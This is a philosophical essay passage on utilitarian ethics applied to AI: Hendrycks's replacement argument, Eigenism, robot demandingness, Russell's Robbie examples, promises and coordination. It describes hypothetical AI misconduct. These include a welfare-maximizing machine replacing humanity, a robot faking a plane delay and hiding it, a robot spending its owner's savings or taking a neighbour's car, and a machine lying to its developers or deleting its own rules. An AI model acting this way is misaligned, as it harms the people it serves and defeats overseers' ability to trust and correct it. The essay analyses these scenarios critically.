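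Hendrycks treats the 10 percent as utilitarians, but someone could expect AI to be morally superior because it will be more honest or more just. He also points to staff with roots in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources. These ties are weak evidence of what anyone would do in a crisis, and he acknowledges that the people he names may not endorse extinction at all.

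Some of the best-known people who accept AI replacing humans don't argue from welfare. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Google co-founder Larry Page thinks superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution", and that the computer scientist Richard Sutton has said people should not resist succession. Hendrycks classes both as accelerationists, who want more intelligence and complexity in the universe. He thinks utilitarians are more dangerous than accelerationists because they are more influential and sound kinder.

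He recommends that the US government eventually block utilitarians' influence on AI development as an "insider threat". A policy aimed at employees' moral beliefs would need much better evidence about those employees than a valid argument about utilitarianism.

### Utilitarian replies

In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who shared the essay called it well informed. A commenter replied that effective altruists worry almost obsessively about human extinction. The commenter also said that a utilitarian can have good reasons to want humans to survive and stay in control, because AI systems might be incapable of well-being, have lives full of suffering, or fail to create a good future.

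In *The Problem(s) with Utilitarianism*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith recalls that for years after a period of depression, he would yell as if angry, or run from a swerving car with his heart pounding, yet feel calm inside. If a human's behaviour can be this misleading about his feelings, a program's behaviour is presumably a worse guide to whether it feels anything. Smith thinks utilitarians have no good way to weigh experiences they can't observe, and that AI will make this old problem much harder to ignore.

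Uncertainty about whether digital minds are conscious may not be enough to stop a machine that maximizes expected welfare from replacing humans with them. Suppose conscious digital minds would get 1,000 times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, and the machine assigns a 10 percent probability to their being happy in this way. Their expected welfare is still 100 times the human figure. The possibility of suffering can reverse the result. If the machine also assigns a separate 11 percent probability to these minds being equally miserable, their expected welfare falls to −10 times the human figure, and keeping the humans is better.

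Doubt about whether digital minds would be conscious also gives a utilitarian a reason to wait. If humans survive for another century of research on consciousness, they can still create digital minds afterwards, but if the machine replaces everyone with minds that turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. This argument weakens as the evidence improves, and it would not apply to a machine that was certain about consciousness.

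Whether uncertainty about morality would protect humans depends on how the machine handles it. Shulman and Bostrom note that, under some methods, the machine should give everything to super-beneficiaries even if it thinks this is probably wrong, because so much is at stake if it's right. They find it more plausible that the machine should reserve something for existing people even if it thinks this is probably not the best use of the resources. A designer who relied on moral uncertainty to protect humans would therefore also have to choose how the machine handles it.

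A utilitarian AI has a stronger reason to compromise with humans while they still have some power. Suppose an attempt to take everything for digital minds would succeed half the time and otherwise achieve nothing, while a compromise that gives digital minds nearly everything would succeed 90 percent of the time. The expected value of the attempt is 0.5 of the maximum, and that of the compromise is about 0.9. A utilitarian should then prefer the compromise, even without caring about humans in particular. This reason would not apply to an AI that nobody could resist.

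Other consequentialists reject the total view. Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of this view, people have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm those who already exist. The philosopher Nicholas Agar similarly argued that humans have reason not to create beings whose claims would override their own. However, the strict view also implies that nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. It also stops protecting humans from super-beneficiaries' claims once super-beneficiaries exist, because their happiness then counts too.

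Averaging welfare doesn't help, since replacing people with happier beings raises the average too. Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't help either, as long as each additional happy life still adds value. One could instead give diminishing weight to each group's total welfare. If digital minds were 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare, and the value of a group's welfare were its square root, the best division would leave humans about 0.1 percent of the resources. With logarithms instead of square roots, humans would get half. But this share depends on how groups are defined. If 99 kinds of digital mind each counted as a separate group, the logarithmic rule would give humans only 1 percent.

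One can also accept the conclusion. Every generation dies and is replaced by another, and an impartial utilitarian may see no special loss if the next one is digital. The people alive at the time would lose a great deal if the machine killed them, but the utilitarian counts that loss and judges it outweighed. One forum commenter complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because he dislikes where it leads, and observed that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. This is a fair point about the argument's form, but slavery benefited some existing people at the expense of others, whereas most beneficiaries of replacement would exist only if someone created them.

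Another commenter argued that even people who want AI to succeed humanity should not hurry to build superintelligence, because a misaligned system would pursue an arbitrary goal and might make nobody happy, human or digital.

### Eigenism

Hendrycks's alternative is to give up impartiality. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent should weight each being's welfare by how closely that being is connected to it:

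*S* = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the welfare of being *i*, and *c*ᵢ is its connectedness to the agent, from 0 to 1. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else, and a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. Hendrycks thinks the right values lie in between.

He measures connectedness by shared information. He pictures an agent's identity as a mosaic of tiles, such as memories, skills and traits. In the simplest version of the formula, the credit for each of the agent's tiles is split equally among all the beings that carry it. Suppose Ada's identity has ten equally informative tiles. Four are hers alone, she shares four with her daughter, and she shares two with everyone in a town of 1,000 people, including her daughter.

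| | Connectedness to Ada |
|---|---|
| Ada | 0.6002 |
| Her daughter | 0.2002 |
| Each of the 998 others | 0.0002 |

Ada should therefore care about her daughter roughly 1,000 times as much as she does about any other neighbour. Under the same rule, if a million digital minds carried the same two common tiles, they would divide the existing credit among themselves, so they could not outweigh her by multiplying.

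It gives less protection against a single being with enormous welfare, because at any positive weight, a large enough welfare can dominate the total. The two common tiles contribute 0.2 times the average welfare of everyone who carries them, so if half of the 998 strangers died painlessly and the survivors' welfare stayed the same, Ada's total would not change. Hendrycks welcomes this result for identical copies of a program, and compares deleting them to closing browser tabs, but the result is hard to accept for people. He says his formula is only a starting point and that better measures of connectedness may exist.

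Forum commenters raised the related objection that the theory seems to recommend favouring people of one's own sex, race or nation, since people often have more in common with them. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. But a commenter noted that, by the paper's figures, the family dog has about 75 percent of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

Connectedness may not favour humans over machines either. Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that if people may favour those who share their social lives, an AI assistant could count for more than a distant human stranger. An AI system that followed Eigenism would centre its concern on its own identity, and other AI systems might share far more of that identity than people do. Hendrycks hopes that long, distinctive shared histories would make human flourishing part of an AI system's own interest. Such histories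 might protect the system's regular users, but they would offer much less protection to people it has never met.

### Safe AI and moral AI

Nearly everyone would consider the machine in the replacement argument dangerous, even though it is moral by utilitarian standards. An AI system can also be safe without being moral. For example, an abusive, lying chatbot would be safe if it could talk only to a few researchers who knew not to trust it. Designers therefore have to decide whether to put safety or morality first when the two conflict.

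There is a good case for safety even if utilitarianism is true. Suppose a designer is 90 percent sure that utilitarianism is correct, 90 percent sure that training has instilled it in the machine, and 90 percent sure that the machine has applied it correctly in deciding whether to replace humanity. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 73 percent, which is far too low for an irreversible decision about everyone. A utilitarian can therefore refuse, as a matter of decision procedure, to let any machine act on the calculation, while still thinking that a world of super-beneficiaries would be best.

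The replacement argument shows that total welfare, as an objective, contains nothing that protects human beings in particular. A designer who wants humans to survive has to add that protection or show that something else will provide it. The argument doesn't refute utilitarianism, since a theory can be true even if people hate its conclusions. It also can't show how likely such a machine is, because it assumes a perfect objective, conscious digital minds and the power to reallocate resources.

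Moral philosophers can reasonably set utility monsters aside because none exist. AI designers have less justification for ignoring them, because a capable AI trying to maximize welfare would have a reason to create them.

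## The objection that utilitarianism demands too much, applied to a machine

In the replacement argument, humans lose everything to beings that get more welfare from the same resources. A more everyday objection, which critics have long made, is that utilitarianism asks too much of ordinary people who try to live by it. This objection seems not to apply to a machine with no life of its own, but such a machine also owns nothing, so when it helps one person, someone else usually has to give something up.

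### The objection as made about people

Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) during a refugee crisis in East Bengal. He imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes matters very little next to a death. The principle behind this judgement is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so. The principle applies regardless of distance, so a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim as a neighbour's child. It also applies regardless of how many others could help, since idle bystanders at the pond would not excuse him.

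Singer concludes that there is so much preventable suffering in the world that we ought to be "working full time" to relieve it. He allows that people who wear themselves out become less effective, but that justifies only as much rest as the work requires.

Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* reviews some ways philosophers have resisted such conclusions. Bernard Williams objected that utilitarianism threatens people's integrity, because it requires them to drop the projects at the centre of their lives whenever other people's interests add up to more. Samuel Scheffler proposed letting people multiply their own interests by some number before adding everything up. With a multiplier of 5, someone could keep an evening worth 10 points to her instead of giving it up to provide a stranger with 40, because her 10 would count as 50. In a 1982 essay on moral saints, Susan Wolf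 argued that someone who was always as good as possible would have no time for novels, the oboe or tennis, and that we should not want such a life for ourselves or the people we love.

### Taking away the agent's life

All these objections depend on facts about the person who is supposed to help. The simple objection about sacrifice assumes that the person's life can get worse. Williams's objection assumes that the person has projects they care about, Scheffler's that they have interests whose weight can be multiplied, and Wolf's that their life could have had other good things in it.

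A household robot with no welfare has no interests of its own, so multiplying their weight by 5 or by 5 million still gives zero. It doesn't get tired, so Singer's allowance for overwork covers only charging and repairs. Stuart Russell says in *Human Compatible* (2019) that humans have rights that may conflict with a supposed duty to act for others, and that machines do not. We don't expect people to die to save others, but he thinks we will certainly require robots to give up their existence to save human lives. Working full time to relieve suffering, a very harsh standard for a person, is a reasonable specification for a robot.

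Williams also objected that utilitarianism makes agents as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, and this objection applies even to an agent with no life of its own. *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) argues that the agent's sacrifices are a distraction, and that if utilitarianism is too demanding, it is because it holds us responsible for too much. A robot would not resent this responsibility, but people would notice the effects. A robot cook that considered itself responsible for every preventable death would have a reason to read the neighbours' medical letters and disable the car of a man who had been drinking.

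A utilitarian can reply that robots should stick to their jobs because dividing up the work gets better results. That is probably true of most robots, but a robot that could do its neighbours' jobs better than they do would no longer have this reason to stick to its own.

Part of Wolf's argument also applies to a machine. She thought a saint would have trouble justifying an interest in gourmet cooking. A saintly robot would have the same trouble, so it would serve its owner plain food.

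### Who pays when the machine can't

Singer gives away part of his own salary. A robot has no salary, so if it followed his principle with access to its owner's bank account, it would give away her savings. It might also take a neighbour's car to drive a stranger to hospital, or pester a retired nurse until she went back to work. These people could object that the machine had used their property or time without permission, which is different from objecting that morality requires too much of the one who acts.

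Help can harm even the people who receive it. *When Does ‘Can’ imply ‘Ought’?* distinguishes agent-relative, recipient-relative and ideal-relative costs, all of which can limit a duty to help. Only agent-relative costs disappear when the helper has no welfare. For instance, a town that relied on free robot doctors might lose its own doctors and be worse off if the robots later went elsewhere.

In Russell's example, a robot's owner, Harriet, comes home very hungry after a day with no time for lunch. Her robot, Robbie, tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, so it is leaving and she should make her own dinner. Russell remarks that nobody would buy such a robot, so no company would build one and humanity would get no benefit. He calls this the Somalia problem and thinks utilitarian robots can't work without a solution to it.

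Russell's "nobody" is too strong, because an aid agency would want a robot that went to Somalia. He is probably right about households, though, and a utilitarian has to accept his reason because it concerns results. Suppose a company can choose how much of its robots' time goes to strangers. The sales figures in this example are invented.

| Share of time for strangers | Robots sold | Help for strangers, in full-time robots |
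|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Strangers do best at 10 percent, and owners also do much better than at 50 percent. Singer discusses a similar argument about people, which he attributes to Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson, that they may ignore a moral code altogether if it is far too demanding. He replies that what people will do depends greatly on what those around them do and expect. Giving 5 percent of one's income looks generous only in a society where hardly anyone gives more. Robot owners might likewise get used to sharing, and the best setting would then rise. Harriet's only protection in this calculation is that she can refuse to buy a robot, and she would lose it if a government bought the robots and assigned them to households.

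Russell suggests several remedies. Robbie could have some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Society could compensate her for the time Robbie spends on other people. Robots could also coordinate so that they don't all go to Somalia at once. Singer noticed the same problem with donors. If everyone gives as much as possible at the same time, without expecting others to, the relief fund receives more than it can use and some of the sacrifice is wasted. A million copies of one program could easily cause the same waste by all reaching the same conclusion at once. Singer answered that later donors can see how much is still needed. Robots in constant contact could do this better than people.

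An assistant that is only software would rarely have to leave one person to help another, because one copy could plan Harriet's dinner while another helped a clinic in Somalia. The dispute would then be over who pays for the computing.

### Loyalty to the owner

Complete loyalty to an owner also causes problems. In another of Russell's examples, Harriet has forgotten her anniversary dinner and arranged to meet the secretary-general that evening. Robbie arranges for the secretary-general's plane to be delayed and blames a computer malfunction. A loyal robot carrying groceries might also walk past someone having a heart attack because stopping would let Harriet's ice cream melt. Russell doubts that making owners legally liable would help, because a loyal robot would take care that nobody found out.

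He therefore wants a robot that gives Harriet extra weight without ignoring everyone else. This is Scheffler's multiplier, applied to the owner instead of the agent, and it has the same flaw. Suppose dinner is worth 5 points to Harriet, and a stranger would gain 50 from Robbie's help. If Harriet's welfare is multiplied by 11, dinner counts as 55 and Robbie stays home. But with the same weight, Robbie would also steal something worth 40 points to a stranger to give Harriet 5 points. The philosopher Shelly Kagan made this objection to Scheffler, whose rule would let people harm others for their own benefit as readily as it lets them decline to help.

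The Overcoming Bias review *Russell's Human Compatible* points out that giving any extra weight to Harriet's interests could lead her robot, Robbie, to steal or jump queues for her. The reviewer isn't very worried, because if most people had such robots, the robots would watch one another and discourage cheating. That would help people whose robots were about as capable as Harriet's, but anyone too poor to own a robot would be an easy target.

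Robbie could instead favour Harriet when choosing whom to help, but never harm anyone for her sake. That requires a distinction between harming people and failing to help them. A utilitarian can accept this distinction as a useful rule, but not as part of what makes an outcome good.

### Costs to those left without help

Sobel argues that the demandingness objection itself depends on a similar distinction. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Under consequentialism, Joe must give her a kidney, and critics say this is too much to ask of him. But a morality that lets Joe keep both kidneys lets Sally die, which is a larger loss. Consequentialism is the more demanding theory only if the costs morality requires people to bear matter more than the costs it allows to befall them. Anyone who thinks they do has already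 rejected consequentialism, so the objection can't be the reason for rejecting it.

Sobel concedes that people would give up much more over a lifetime by obeying consequentialism than by obeying its main rivals. He answers that the burdens on those left without help are typically just as large and constant. *The Demandingness Objection*, a textbook chapter, suggests that utilitarians may call the rival theories too demanding, because those theories place greater burdens on the people least able to bear them.

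This doesn't show that the two kinds of cost matter equally. *Dimensions of Demandingness*, a response to Sobel's argument and to similar ones by Kagan and Liam Murphy, discusses three sets of cases in which people seem to treat some costs as more demanding than others. It argues that we can explain each set, but each in a different way. In a later chapter, *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel stands by his original argument and says that the objection succeeds only if it explains which costs are especially demanding.

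One natural explanation in Joe's case is that the kidney is part of his own body, over which he has special authority. Robbie has no such authority over itself, so any permission to stay at home has to come from Harriet. She might say that she can use her oven without first asking who needs it more, and that the same is true of Robbie. This is reasonable in many cases, but if Robbie walked past Singer's pond, few people would excuse it for letting the child drown because water damages its motors, even if the repairs would cost Harriet $500. Singer would then ask why she may refuse to spend the same $500 on saving a child in Somalia.

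The objection helps even less when a machine imposes the sacrifice. Some critics might say that the burden lies in having to make the sacrifice oneself. Sobel observes that, on this version, a morality that had others remove Joe's kidney by force would demand less of him than one that told him to donate it. A utilitarian surgical robot could therefore reduce the demands on Joe by operating on him without his consent. To object to the operation, Joe would need a right to refuse it.

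### Machines that have interests

If a machine has welfare, the original objections apply to it again. One response is to make sure it enjoys the sacrifices. Schwitzgebel (2025) rejects this response in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, using the example of Klara, the Artificial Friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara has humanlike intelligence and emotions, and her makers designed her to want nothing more than to serve a girl called Josie. She is happy, and would gladly die to make Josie's life even modestly better.

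Schwitzgebel thinks it would be an atrocity to build Klara. He calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. A safe and aligned system would never reject its designers' values or rebel against oppression. But he argues that any being with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both, because self-respect requires it. So no AI with that standing should be safe and aligned. He doesn't object to safe and aligned machines that lack such standing, and he would allow an exception if building one Klara were the only way to save humanity.

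The philosopher Steve Petersen defends AI servants by comparing them to people who are content to wash dishes for a living, and to soldiers who throw themselves on a grenade to save a child. Schwitzgebel answers that a dishwasher with self-respect will quit if conditions get bad enough. It may be admirable for a soldier to die for a child, but it would be a mistake to die to save the child's left hand, or to spare a comrade a 5 percent risk of death. A fully safe and aligned machine would sacrifice itself even in those last two cases.

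A utilitarian machine might refuse to throw itself on the grenade. Suppose the machine and the comrade each have 40 equally good years ahead of them. By dying, the machine would lose 40 years to save an expected 2 of the comrade's. Utilitarianism forbids this because the machine's welfare counts as much as anyone's, whereas Klara gives her own almost no weight. But if the machine has a backup and would lose only a day's memories, it should throw itself on the grenade.

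Whether a being that enjoys helping loses anything by it depends on what welfare is. On the hedonic account, Klara's years of service are as good for her as they feel. Schwitzgebel accepts that a world full of delighted AI servants would probably be good by classical utilitarian standards, and says that he and classical utilitarians will probably just have to disagree. But even on the hedonic account, if Klara dies for a small benefit to Josie, Klara loses all the pleasure she would have had later. On the preference account, she may lose nothing even by dying, if Josie's good is all she wants. On an objective-list account that includes self-respect or autonomy, her life lacks something however much she enjoys it.

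One could add that Klara would not exist if her makers had not wanted a servant. Schwitzgebel replies with the example of a couple who agree to have a child only if they can give it a happy life and then painlessly kill it at nine to save money. The child might prefer this life to none, but the parents still act wrongly. A utilitarian can agree that they act wrongly, because letting the child live would normally be better still. The same reasoning would favour giving Klara more independence only if independence made her life better or did enough good for others.

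The reply also assumes that the being enjoys the particular kind of help that utilitarianism requires. Klara is devoted to Josie. If a needier child lived across town, utilitarianism would require Klara to leave Josie and give up the central project of her life, which is the kind of demand Williams objected to. Russell's remedy of building in some loyalty to the owner would produce the same conflict in any robot with feelings. A designer could avoid the conflict by making the robot equally happy to help anyone, but the robot would then leave its owner to help needier people in Somalia.

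## Arguments about promises, trust and coordination

A robot that leaves its owner to help needier strangers may also be breaking a promise to her. In 1930 the philosopher W. D. Ross objected that utilitarians take promises too lightly. If keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good for one person, breaking it would do 1,001 for someone else, and there are no other effects, an act-utilitarian has to break it. Ross thought it obvious that one extra unit is not enough to justify breaking the promise.

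Ross held that a promise creates a *prima facie* duty, which gives way only to a stronger duty. On this view, a nurse could break her promise to Ada to save a life, but not to relieve one more backache. Hurka (2014), in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, argues that Sidgwick's case against deontology fails largely because he never clearly grasped the idea of a *prima facie* duty.

Utilitarians usually reply that the example ignores the effects of promises. Liberman (2020) explains that straightforward act consequentialists think a promise matters because it raises someone's expectations, and that people should keep it only to the extent that keeping it has better results than disappointing that person. *A plethora of promises* points out an odd consequence of this reply, which is that if reassuring people does good, utilitarians may have a duty to make promises that most of us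 consider optional. The reply also assumes that a utilitarian's promise would raise anyone's expectations in the first place.

### Hodgson's circle

D. H. Hodgson claimed in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967) that acting on the act-utilitarian principle would probably have worse results than acting on ordinary moral rules, even if nobody misapplied it. He imagined a society in which everyone is a perfect act-utilitarian and everyone knows it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* sets out his argument in steps, which we can apply to a simple case where Ann promises to bring a parcel to Ben at the station at six.

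1. The promise is useful only if Ben expects Ann to keep it, because otherwise he won't go to the station.
2. Ann will go only if going has the best results, which it will only if Ben is there.
3. So Ann will go only if she believes that Ben expects her.
4. Ben knows this, so he will expect her only if he believes that she believes that he expects her.
5. Neither of them has any reason to form the first of these beliefs. Ben stays at home, Ann does too, and the promise has achieved nothing.

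Someone who keeps promises simply because she made them escapes at step 2, since she would go to the station anyway.

Hodgson made the same argument about telling the truth. Ann has a reason to tell Ben the truth only if he will believe her, and he has a reason to believe her only if he thinks she expects him to. If he were going to assume the opposite of whatever she said, she would do better to lie.

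According to the MIT handout, even a sound version of this argument would show only that people should not always live by act-utilitarianism, not that the theory is false. Most utilitarians already accept that people should not always live by it. Adrian Piper goes further in *Classical Utilitarianism and the Free Rider*, arguing that nobody can consistently describe an ideal society of publicly known act-utilitarians.

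### Replies by Lewis and Singer

The philosopher David Lewis replied to Hodgson in 1972. According to his abstract on PhilArchive, Hodgson tacitly assumes that his utilitarians know only what he puts into the example. But Ben might also know that Ann has turned up the last fifty times. He can use that as evidence that she will come again, and once he expects her, she has a reason to go.

This answers the claim that act-utilitarians can never rely on one another, but it doesn't explain how they came to keep the first fifty appointments. Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Lewis and Allan Gibbard discuss particular cases of truth-telling, when they should first ask whether the general practice could exist.

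Peter Singer tried to show how it could start. There are many ways for a statement to be false and only one for it to be true, so he thought that Ann would do better to tell the truth even if there were only a 50-50 chance that Ben would believe her. Suppose Ben needs one of several buses and is equally likely to believe or disbelieve Ann. If he disbelieves her, he picks at random from the other buses. His chances of catching the right one are:

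| | Ten buses | Two buses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann names the right bus | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ann names a wrong bus | 1/18 | 1/2 |

With ten buses, Ann should tell the truth. Ben can work this out, so he becomes more likely to believe her, which gives her a stronger reason to tell the truth. But the MIT handout points out that she has no such reason with two buses.

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, raises the more basic objection that Ben might ignore Ann and pick a bus at random whatever she said. J. L. Mackie had asked why he couldn't avoid bumping into someone on the pavement by calling "Go to your left!", since both would want to get past. Regan agrees that this would work today. But in a world where people had never used speech to communicate, a passer-by would have better reason to think that Mackie was exercising his voice than giving an instruction.

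Singer also argued that act-utilitarians have a reason to support truth-telling and promise-keeping, because these practices are useful. Hodgson had already answered that anyone who formed the habit of keeping promises even when breaking one would do more good would have partly given up act-utilitarianism. Supporting the practice is also often a weak reason to keep a particular promise, because one broken promise rarely does the practice much damage.

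Regan seems right to conclude that Hodgson's critics show that act-utilitarians can have a practice of keeping promises, but not that they will. If people generally keep their promises, each person has a reason to help maintain the practice. If they generally don't, a single kept promise will hardly change anyone's expectations, and everyone can go on breaking promises without violating act-utilitarianism.

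### Two people with buttons

Regan found the same problem in a case that involves no promises. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. Neither can influence what the other does. The value of the result depends on both of them:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes, so the result is worth 6. If Whiff alone had pushed, the result would have been worth 0, so he did the best he could given what Poof did. The same is true of Poof. Both have followed act-utilitarianism perfectly, yet the result is 4 points short of the best one. They would also have followed it if they had both pushed, so act-utilitarianism permits the best result here but doesn't guarantee it.

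Mackie thought that two rational people of goodwill would obviously both push. Regan agrees that they should, but he doesn't think act-utilitarianism requires it, because under that theory the rightness of each person's act depends on what the other actually does.

Whiff and Poof could also each assume that the other is equally likely to push or not. Pushing then has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has an expected value of 3, so both push. But this works only because of the particular numbers. If the outcome were worth 5 when only Whiff pushed, Whiff would still push (7.5 against 3), but Poof would not (5 against 5.5). The outcome would then be worth 5, which is less than if neither pushed.

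An agreement doesn't necessarily help either. If Whiff and Poof agree to push, then under act utilitarianism each should keep the agreement if the other does and break it if the other doesn't. If both break it, the outcome is again worth 6, and neither has done anything wrong by that standard.

In an example that Regan adapts from Gerald Barnes, 1,000 people live under a dictator. An uprising by 500 of them would topple him, but he would execute the members of any smaller group, and his secret police would catch anyone who tried to organize an uprising. If nobody rebels, each person is doing the best he can, because a lone rebel would only get himself killed.

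Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, applies the point to careers. A talented graduate called Henry wants to work for political reform. An organization that advises altruists tells him to get a well-paid job and give to effective charities instead, because reform needs many people and is therefore unlikely. Henry realizes that many of his equally talented friends have received the same advice, and that reform is unlikely partly because they all took it. Hayward concludes that act-utilitarianism can't be a complete account of moral reasons, even for someone who cares only about welfare. As career advice, the argument depends on how many graduates are in Henry's position. If there are fifty and the reform needs a million supporters, they should probably all give to charity.

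### Regan's co-operative solution

Regan proves that no theory of the form "do the act which..." can guarantee the best result for whatever group of people follows it. His alternative, co-operative utilitarianism, also tells people how to go about deciding. Each person should:

1. be ready to take part in a joint plan with anyone else who is willing;
2. find out who else is willing and understands the situation;
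3. find out what everyone else is going to do;
4. work out the best plan for the willing group, given what the others will do;
5. do his own part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps, they both push and get 10. If Poof is selfish and will not push, Whiff finds this out at the second and third steps and does not push either, which gives 6 instead of 0. Someone who finds no partners acts as an act-utilitarian would.

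Most of the difficulty is in the second step. If Whiff and Poof each mistook the other for someone unwilling, neither would push, and they would end up at 6 again. Whiff has to know that Poof is willing, that Poof knows Whiff is willing, and so on. Regan constructs a procedure to show that they can establish this without circularity or infinitely many steps. But he guarantees the best result only for people who carry out the procedure correctly, which includes being right about one another's intentions.

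### Reasons for secrecy

People can identify willing partners more easily if everyone is open about how they make decisions, but utilitarians sometimes have a reason not to be open. If the nurse breaks her promise to Ada in order to do more good elsewhere, she does less damage to people's trust in nurses when nobody finds out. Sidgwick accepted this and saw that it also applies to utilitarianism itself. In a passage reproduced in Pomona College teaching notes, he concludes that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He added that a utilitarian might reasonably want most people to reject some of his own conclusions.

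Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Hooker replies in *Publicity in morality* (2010) and defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for people to acknowledge publicly, teach and use to justify themselves to others.

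Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a theory esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it. An esoteric theory can still be true, but its supporters' public statements are harder to interpret. The economist Bryan Caplan notes in *Singer and the Noble Lie* that Peter Singer once made much heavier demands but later proposed giving about 10 percent of one's income. Caplan suspects that, to avoid putting people off, Singer was hiding what utilitarianism requires. This is only a guess, but it is hard to rule out, because a utilitarian might deny it even if it were true.

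The same would apply to a utilitarian machine. Suppose its developers ask whether it would ever deceive them. It might say no because that is true, or because it has calculated that a reassuring lie would do the most good. An act-utilitarian machine would therefore be hard to supervise by asking it questions.

*Utility, Publicity, and Manipulation* argues that in Sidgwick's ideal community, where everyone is in effect an act-utilitarian, anyone who knew what a person had done would also know why. People who don't share a machine's principles, or can't follow its calculations, could know what it had done without knowing why.

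### Software that others can inspect

Hodgson and Regan wrote about people, so we can only infer what their arguments imply for software. Readable code could give Hodgson's circle the starting point it lacks. Suppose a robot's program makes it keep its promises unless breaking one would do at least 50 points more good. Anyone who has read the program, or trusts someone who has, can expect the robot to keep nearly all its promises. They don't need to know what it believes about their expectations.

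If the program instead maximizes welfare one act at a time, letting people read it could make things worse. Suppose a hospital robot tells Ada every evening that it will look in on her at midnight. She sleeps well, which is worth 10 points, only if she is sure it will come. On one night in five, another patient would gain 2 points more from the visit than she would, so the robot visits that patient instead. Ada has read the code but doesn't know which nights these will be, so she sleeps badly every night. Over 100 nights, the 20 diverted visits add 40 points, but Ada loses 1,000 from poor sleep.

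The robot can't win back her trust by visiting more often, because she already knows what the code will make it do. Hodgson made a similar assumption when he argued that a dictator known to be an act-utilitarian could not deter crime by punishing it. Punishing the last possible crime would deter nobody, so the dictator would not punish it. Everyone would know this, so punishing the crime before it would be pointless, and so on back to the first. Regan replied that the argument works only if people's expectations stay the same whatever the dictator does. Real people who saw him punish someone would expect him to do it again, which gives him a reason to punish. Regan's reply is convincing for dictators, but much less so for a program whose code everyone has read.

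A utilitarian designer would therefore do better to give the robot the promise-keeping rule, which sacrifices 40 points to gain 1,000. The robot must not be able to delete the rule, because once Ada was asleep, deleting it would do more good. Ada also needs to know that the robot is running the code she read. This kind of reassurance is hard to get from a trained neural network, because reading the numbers that make up most of it does not reliably reveal whether it will keep a promise. People would have to judge the system by its behaviour instead, and experiments can test how far they trust utilitarian machines in practice.

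### Software that runs as many copies

If Whiff and Poof are copies of one program with identical inputs and no randomness, they will always make the same choice. The results worth 0 then can't happen, which leaves only those worth 10 and 6. Regan rejected this kind of reasoning for people, because Whiff can't assume that Poof would match whatever he did. That would seem to require each to cause the other's choice.

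Two copies of an AI system make the same choice, though neither causes the other's. But act-utilitarianism as Regan interprets it takes the other copy's choice as given, so two copies that both fail to push their buttons still satisfy it. A designer could avoid this by having each copy pick whatever would be best for all the copies to do. This is close to co-operative utilitarianism, except that the copies don't have to find partners.

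Being identical can also be a disadvantage. In another of Regan's examples, the result is worth 3 if both agents push, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Identical copies that don't randomize will make the same choice, so they can't get the 4. If each pushes at random, the best probability is 0.8, which gives an average of 3.2. If they have serial numbers and only the odd-numbered copy pushes, they get the full 4.

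An assistant that gives career advice to a million people could easily put them all in Henry's position. Henry wondered whether the organization should have considered its influence on so many people, but decided that this wasn't the real problem, since he and his friends could have reached the same conclusion on their own. A developer does have to consider that influence, because one change to the program can alter a million answers. If joining a campaign makes sense only when many others join too, the assistant could tell each user so and ask who is willing, which is Regan's second step.

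### Software that deals repeatedly with the same people

Repeated dealings make it easier for utilitarians to keep promises. Norbert Hoerster suggested that someone who kept all his agreements could change other people's expectations. Regan thinks this could work at most among people who know each other well, because strangers would hardly notice. An assistant that talks to the same person every day is in a similar position to a close friend, and breaking a promise would make it much less useful to that person.

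Software sold under one name may have an even stronger reason to keep its promises, since people who hear that one copy broke a promise will probably trust the other copies less. But this reason is only as strong as the future benefits of being trusted. A utilitarian assistant might keep many small promises and still break one when enough welfare was at stake, or when it expected nobody to find out.

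A good record is also evidence only about the program that produced it. If the developer replaces the assistant's model overnight, Ada's hundred good nights with the old model are much weaker evidence about whether the new one will come at midnight.

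## Programs and robots built to calculate the best outcome

The hospital robot that promised to visit Ada at midnight could calculate, by some unexplained method, that another patient would gain 2 points more from the visit. Utilitarians have tried since the eighteenth century to explain how to get such numbers, and in the last few decades engineers have built a few machines that use them.

### Bentham's seven dimensions

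Bentham set out a procedure in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He listed seven things that affect the value of a pleasure or pain:
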